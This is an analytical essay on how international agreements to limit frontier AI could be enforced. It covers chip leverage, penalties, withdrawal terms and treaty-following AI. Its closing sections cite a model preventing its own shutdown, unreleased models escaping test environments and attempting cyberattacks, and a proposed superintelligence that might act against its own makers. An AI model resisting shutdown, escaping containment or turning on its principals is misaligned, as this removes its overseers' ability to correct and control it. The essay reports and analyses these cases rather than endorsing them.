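Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes an arrangement in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any one of them can halt development by withholding its key. Giving every member this power makes a response very likely, but it also makes mistakes and abuse more likely. Suppose there are three key holders, who decide independently. Each is 90 per cent likely to withhold its key after a real breach and 5 per cent likely to do so when there has been none:

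| Who must withhold a key to stop the chips | Chips stop after a real breach | Chips stop without a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 99.9% | 14% |
| Any two | 97% | 0.7% |
| All three | 73% | 0.01% |

Requiring two of the three keys is the best rule here, but the United States and China would have to trust a third party with the deciding key. The key holders would also not be fully independent, since they might all rely on the same mistaken intelligence report.

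Chip licensing also faces practical obstacles. Millions of chips already in use were not designed to need licences, and a state that makes its own chips could leave the feature out. If hospitals and banks ran on the same hardware, other states might hesitate to switch it off, or threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Finke hopes for such infrastructure but plans for an agreement without it, in which a state would comply mainly to protect its reputation.

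### How much leverage do chips provide?

Cutting off a violator's supply of new chips is less drastic than switching off those it already has. It raises S slowly, as the violator falls behind, and makes the next violation harder. How well this would work against China depends on how many chips China can make for itself.

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimates the computing capacity of one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye estimated the site's power capacity from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then worked out which chips would have filled the buildings. Their central estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest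 in the world. This is a comparison of two sites, not of the two countries' total capacity, and at least two other Chinese sites may be as large as Horinger.

Seven per cent would still be enough to break a compute agreement. On the earlier assumptions, Horinger could exceed the MIRI ban's compute limit in about three and a half hours. A run a thousand times larger would take it nearly five months, with an estimated range of three to eleven months. Colossus 2 could finish that larger run in about ten days. Huawei designed all the AI chips that Cottier and Bye count at Horinger, so a foreign cut-off would not stop any of them.

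A cut-off would matter more for future growth. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI chips this year, a quarter of Nvidia's total, and its newest chip has about one-seventh the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei therefore has roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power to sell as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind until 2030, largely because export controls deny China the best lithography machines. But Huawei's newest chip has about half the performance of an H100, so 1.5 million would equal about 750,000 H100s, or roughly nine more Horingers. A country that can add that much in a year can violate a compute limit without any imports.

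China's government is also trying to make itself less vulnerable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that China's plan for a domestic AI supply chain is much older than the American chip controls. The government has signalled that it will make customers keep using Huawei's products and buy abroad only what Chinese firms cannot supply.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, estimates what two American policies would do to the gap in compute. Under one, Chinese firms could rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the other, Washington would strictly enforce its controls on chips and rentals. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have than Chinese firms could use:

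| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentals allowed | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict controls | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The difference between the rows is a rough measure of leverage. Assuming American capacity is the same under both policies, losing access in 2030 would cut Chinese firms' compute by about 70 per cent if China's own production had grown slowly, but by only 40 per cent if it had grown quickly. These figures slightly overstate the leverage, because some of the difference would be chips that China had already bought and could keep.

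Strict controls also leave fewer penalties for a violation. If the United States already denies China every advanced chip, it cannot punish a violation by cutting off the supply. Renting computing power to Chinese firms would allow a better penalty than selling them chips, because a cloud company can end a rental the same day and firms cannot stockpile rented computing power. But in November the US Commerce Department closed a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented American computing power in overseas data centres. This may slow Chinese AI now, but it removes some of the access that the United States could later threaten to cut off.

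A cut-off also needs other suppliers to take part for years. During the Cold War, Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. An AI agreement would probably work better if it restricted a few items that are hard to replace, such as lithography machines and high-speed memory, instead of banning everything useful.

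None of this would deter the United States, which designs most of the chips. China's best threat is to withhold other goods, such as rare earths. Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* describes Washington scaling back its own threats to persuade adversaries not to cripple vital parts of its economy. An agreement would therefore need different penalties for the two powers.

An agreement could also give members something new to lose. Leading states could promise the others a share of the benefits of AI, such as access to models, computing time or new medicines, for as long as they complied. Withholding these benefits saves the enforcer money, so a threat to do so is easier to believe than a threat of most sanctions. However, *Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the research institute LawAI, lists the continued enforcement of these promises among the main obstacles to AI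 agreements. A state that was behind might expect the leader to stop sharing once it was far enough ahead. Sharing the benefits in regular instalments would help, though a violator that expected to build superintelligence would not need them.

### Throttling in exchange for a slower pace

In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed using American leverage earlier, to persuade China to sign. They expect China to refuse permanent second place, so they think the United States must be prepared to threaten throttling to encourage a mutual deal. Their subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, presents this as an exchange, with "pacing" meaning slower AI development.

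The threat would lower the value of staying outside the agreement. Suppose China had a 40 per cent chance of winning an open race. On Aarne and Petrie's values, staying out would be worth 0.54 to it, or 0.27 if throttling halved that chance. A deal worth 0.5 to China would be slightly worse than racing without the threat, but acceptable with it.

The deal would weaken if Chinese chip production improved and the threat faded, because China would again expect 0.54 from racing and would have a reason to leave. To last, the deal would have to be worth more to China than the best alternative it expected later, not just the one it faced when it signed. This supports Salib and Goldstein's emphasis on a mutual deal, with throttling as a way to get one sooner.

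Thorbecke argues that existential risks should not become bargaining chips, and would therefore keep AI safety talks separate from the rest of the economic contest. That is hard to do when the agreement itself limits chips. Throttling would probably confirm the suspicion, already voiced by a Chinese state-linked account, that safety talks are a form of containment. Fear of Chinese retaliation is another problem, and Rhodium Group cites it as one reason Washington may not commit fully to either of its two policies.

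The United States could also use throttling as a penalty, by suspending it when China signs and restoring it if China breaches the agreement. China would then need an equivalent penalty to use against the United States, since otherwise only China would face punishment.

### A pledge to punish more than the gain

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, 2026) proposes a public pledge that violators should lose more than they gained. The pledge would support whatever rules companies and states agreed on separately, without setting limits of its own or creating a new institution.

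Manheim's proposed punisher is the superintelligence itself. A violator may expect to escape all human punishment once it has such a system. But if the system shares human values, it will understand treachery. It may also have learned from its training data that most people wanted treachery punished, and so refuse to reward its makers or even act against them. Manheim thinks it would be hard to keep the pledge out of that data if enough people discussed it beforehand. The worry that this could happen might be enough to deter a developer.

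This is the only penalty considered here that would apply after a violator had won. If winning was worth 2, a government would no longer gain from a violation once it believed there was a 50% chance that its own system would take everything away.

The difficulty is that a government can try to build AI that obeys it whatever the rest of the world thinks. Manheim accepts that this is possible but argues that such a system would be untrustworthy and that building it would be self-defeating. A government confident that it could control its AI would disagree, and such a government is the most likely to cheat. Many people would also object to an AI that punished a whole country for its leaders' decision. Manheim claims only that the pledge would shift incentives at least marginally, and does not think it would ensure safety.

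States could make the same pledge about their own penalties, but "more than it gained" is not always enough. If a timely response removes the gain and imposes an equal additional loss, the violator can expect to lose overall only when the chance of that response is above 50 per cent. At 25 per cent, the additional loss has to be more than three times the gain, or more than four times if the violator keeps its forbidden model. A useful pledge would have to set penalties that account for undetected violations.

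### Penalties that start by themselves

Governments often delay responding to a violation because someone has to decide to act, as happened with the snapback clause in the Iran deal. An AI agreement could attach a penalty to an event that is hard to dispute, such as expelling inspectors, disconnecting a monitoring device or missing the deadline to open a site. Trade benefits or chip supplies could also lapse every three months unless inspectors file a satisfactory report.

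Suppose 60 per cent of violations involved a trigger event and 95 per cent of those met a response. Suppose also that 41 per cent of the rest met one, the rate at which allies honoured defence pacts. The overall response rate, r, would then be 73 per cent instead of 41. Violators would try to avoid the triggers, so r would rise less than this unless the triggers covered most practical ways to cheat.

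Automatic penalties also punish accidents. A broken sensor might cut off a compliant state's chips, so the agreement would need a grace period in which the state could repair the fault or invite an inspection. That period would have to be much shorter than a dangerous training run. Governments could also ignore or repeal an automatic penalty, but they would have to do so openly.

Small breaches need small penalties, since nobody would end the agreement over one. A fixed schedule could deduct several times the excess from the state's next compute allowance. If others caught half of all excesses, a state would have to lose more than twice the excess each time it was caught for cheating to leave it worse off. The schedule should base each penalty on the state's total excess since the agreement began. Otherwise a state could climb far above the limit in small steps and face only small penalties.

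In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council chooses graded responses by consensus, whereas a schedule of penalties agreed in advance would not need the violator's vote. However, a rich state could treat the fines as the cost of continuing the violation. The schedule would therefore need a threshold above which a breach brought the full penalty at once. It would also need separate rules for forbidden research, because the danger of that research depends little on how many computing operations it uses.

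### How hard should it be to leave?

A state that can leave easily has little need to cheat, but one that can never leave may not join. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the compute limit. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

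Finke would also let a state withdraw on four months' notice after an extraordinary event, such as an outsider getting enough chips to match the leading members and starting to build a data centre. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so members would have time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter than Finke's terms. It would require a departing state to give twelve months' notice and, during that time, to help certify that it could no longer train or run dangerous AI. This would take away most of the gain from leaving. Finke's terms would give other states only four months to prepare, after which the departing state could lawfully train any AI it liked. Finke argues for leniency because a state with too little freedom to leave is more likely to violate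 the agreement instead.

A fixed end date brings back the problem of a known last round. Finke expects that developers confident the agreement would lapse would spend the time before then preparing to expand. Members could reduce the problem by voting each year to extend the agreement by a year, which would keep the end about five years away. A state that voted against the extension would give the others a long warning.

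### When penalties keep states out

Penalties sometimes fall on the innocent. Let f be the chance that others wrongly punish a state that has complied, p the chance that they punish a real violator in time (d × r in the earlier formula), and O what a state can expect if it stays out. Complying is then worth 1 − fS. For complying to beat cheating, the penalty must be large enough:

**S > (1 − p)(G − 1)/(p − f).**

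For joining to beat staying out, it must also be small enough:

**S < (1 − O)/f.**

The next table uses Aarne and Petrie's main values and assumes that a state is certain to win the race if its violation goes unanswered, so G is 1.35. It also assumes that other states punish half of all violations in time. One column is for a state with an even chance of winning without an agreement, and the last column is for a leader with a 70 per cent chance.

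| Chance of wrongful punishment, f | Smallest S that deters cheating | Largest S an equal rival would accept | Largest S the leader would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.35 | No limit | No limit |
| 5% | 0.39 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 3.3 | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.58 | 1.6 | 0.28 |

Once wrongful punishment is more than about 12 per cent likely, any penalty large enough to deter the leader from cheating would also keep it from joining. A state evenly matched with its rival would still join, because it has much more to lose from a race. If better detection let others punish 70 per cent of violations in time instead of half, a penalty of 0.21 would deter the leader from cheating without keeping it from joining, even with a 20 per cent chance of wrongful punishment.

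These numbers cover only accidental false accusations. A rival may also make one deliberately, and a government that expects this will estimate a much higher f than an engineer would. Independent inspectors, a right of reply, and compensation for states that turn out to be innocent would all make harsh penalties easier to accept.

### The American case against signing

Some American critics think no terms could make an agreement worthwhile. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat while courts and laws make the United States comply, and because it is behind and would benefit from slowing everyone else down. They compare such cheating to German violations of the Treaty of Versailles, which the other powers knew about and did not punish.

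They also think inspectors could not verify an agreement, because the same model can write a legal brief and then help with a phishing campaign without changing anything an inspector could count. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and talent, while developing AI as fast as possible. They cite estimates that the advantage in these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

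Their point about general-purpose models is a strong objection to limits on deployment but a weaker one to limits on training, because a large training run needs many chips in one place for weeks or months, whatever the finished model will do. Their own policy has a similar weakness, since denying China compute also requires the United States to know where chips go and who uses them. Dodge and Hochberg describe how badly it does this now. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Inspectors inside China would make these leaks easier to find.

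The half-life can also support the opposite conclusion. If the American advantage halves every five to ten years, it will lose 29 to 50 per cent of its value over a five-year agreement, so the United States could probably get better terms now than later.

It is also uncertain whether China is determined to win. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that both countries have a vital interest in averting a race, and that China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. This is limited evidence, since a government could hide such an effort, but Dodge and Hochberg also offer little direct evidence of China's intentions for superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard deterrence and cooperation as alternatives to racing, though they warn that deterrence could lead to military escalation. They also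 think that even a temporary halt at the present frontier could be useful.

The distrust is mutual, and each side can look at the history of American and Soviet arms control and conclude that the other would gain from a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg think arms control mostly benefited the Soviet Union. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), the columnist recalls mentioning American and Soviet nuclear coordination to a counterpart in Beijing, who answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

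### What would the leader and the follower need?

A leader gives up its lead by signing, so it may want something in return. With the earlier values, a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning an open race needs a concession worth 0.08 to sign. The follower would still be better off signing if it made this concession, since it would get only 0.27 from the race and 1 from the agreement.

That concession would get the leader to sign but might not keep it from cheating. If violating first raised its chance of winning to 90 per cent, a race it started by surprise would be worth about 1.22. Without any other penalty, the leader would need a concession of 0.22 to stay. Reducing the advantage of surprise, for example with faster detection, would require giving up less.

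A higher compute limit for the leader is the obvious concession, but it is also the term most likely to offend a follower that refuses to be second for ever. The follower could accept it more easily if it lasted for a fixed period, particularly if the gap narrowed each year. For example, the leader's limit could fall from seven times the follower's to four times over five years. In most of Rhodium's projections, the American advantage falls to between three and five times by 2030 anyway, so neither side would give up much that it could count on. The exception is the projection that combines strict American controls with slow growth in Chinese production, and Americans who expect both would have little reason to accept.

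States could also enter in stages. They might first declare their large data centres, then admit inspectors, then accept a high limit on training and lower it later. A breach in the early stages would bring little gain, and the other states would learn whom not to trust before they had given up anything important. But a patient violator could comply until the last stage, when it would gain most from cheating. And a government that expected superintelligence within two years could not wait for a five-year process.

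Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that a simple halt is easier to design than an agreement that also lets members do safety research and approve new models. Approving models together might require rivals to share algorithms and other secrets. If the halt started to break down, members would have to decide quickly how to handle research and approvals. Carlsmith broadly favours preparing for restraint but worries that international restraint could concentrate power or give authoritarian governments an advantage. Both worries are reasons for a government to prefer an agreement it can leave.

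### Could AI systems keep the promise themselves?

Governments might also use AI to make their commitments more reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents (systems that can pursue a goal with little supervision) that carry out their government's instructions unless doing so would break a particular treaty. States would write the treaty partly for these agents to interpret, and the agents would check their own actions against it.

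This could help most with deployment agreements, which are hard to enforce with chips and inspectors. If a treaty banned attacks on power grids, for instance, a military AI agent would refuse to plan one. Other states would need to monitor fewer individual decisions, so monitoring would reveal fewer secrets. In the earlier sum, the violator's gain would be smaller because it could not use its best systems for the forbidden purpose.

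Such agents might also help enforce limits on research. If they refused to work on a forbidden training run, a violator would have to rely on people and older tools, and the project would take longer.

But a government can avoid the restriction by secretly using an agent without it, so inspectors would still have to check which models a state was running, and models are easy to hide. The agents would also have to refuse every time. If an agent refused a forbidden request 99 per cent of the time and each attempt was independent, a government that asked 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance that the agent complied at least once.

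Current AI systems are not that reliable at following rules. Dodge and Hochberg cite a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model prevented a shutdown in seven of 100 runs, despite an explicit instruction to allow it. Salib and Goldstein refer to more recent incidents in which unreleased models escaped their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. Treaty language is also often ambiguous, and each government might train its agents to interpret it in that government's favour.

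A more ambitious idea is to have AI systems enforce the agreement. States have never had a world authority that they all trusted to punish violators. In theory, rival states could train an AI together, examine it, keep it in joint custody and give it control of chips or even weapons, with instructions to act only after a breach. Unlike a government, it would not hold back from punishing a violator to protect trade or win an election, so r could be close to 100 per cent.

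Each side would have to be sure that the system would follow its instructions and that the other side had not sabotaged its training before accepting this. Examining a model's parameters does not yet show how it will behave. An enforcer with real power could also make its founders' terms permanent, which would favor the states that were strongest when they signed and give the others a reason to object. And if governments could verify that such a powerful system was safe, they would already have solved much of the problem that made them want to limit AI.
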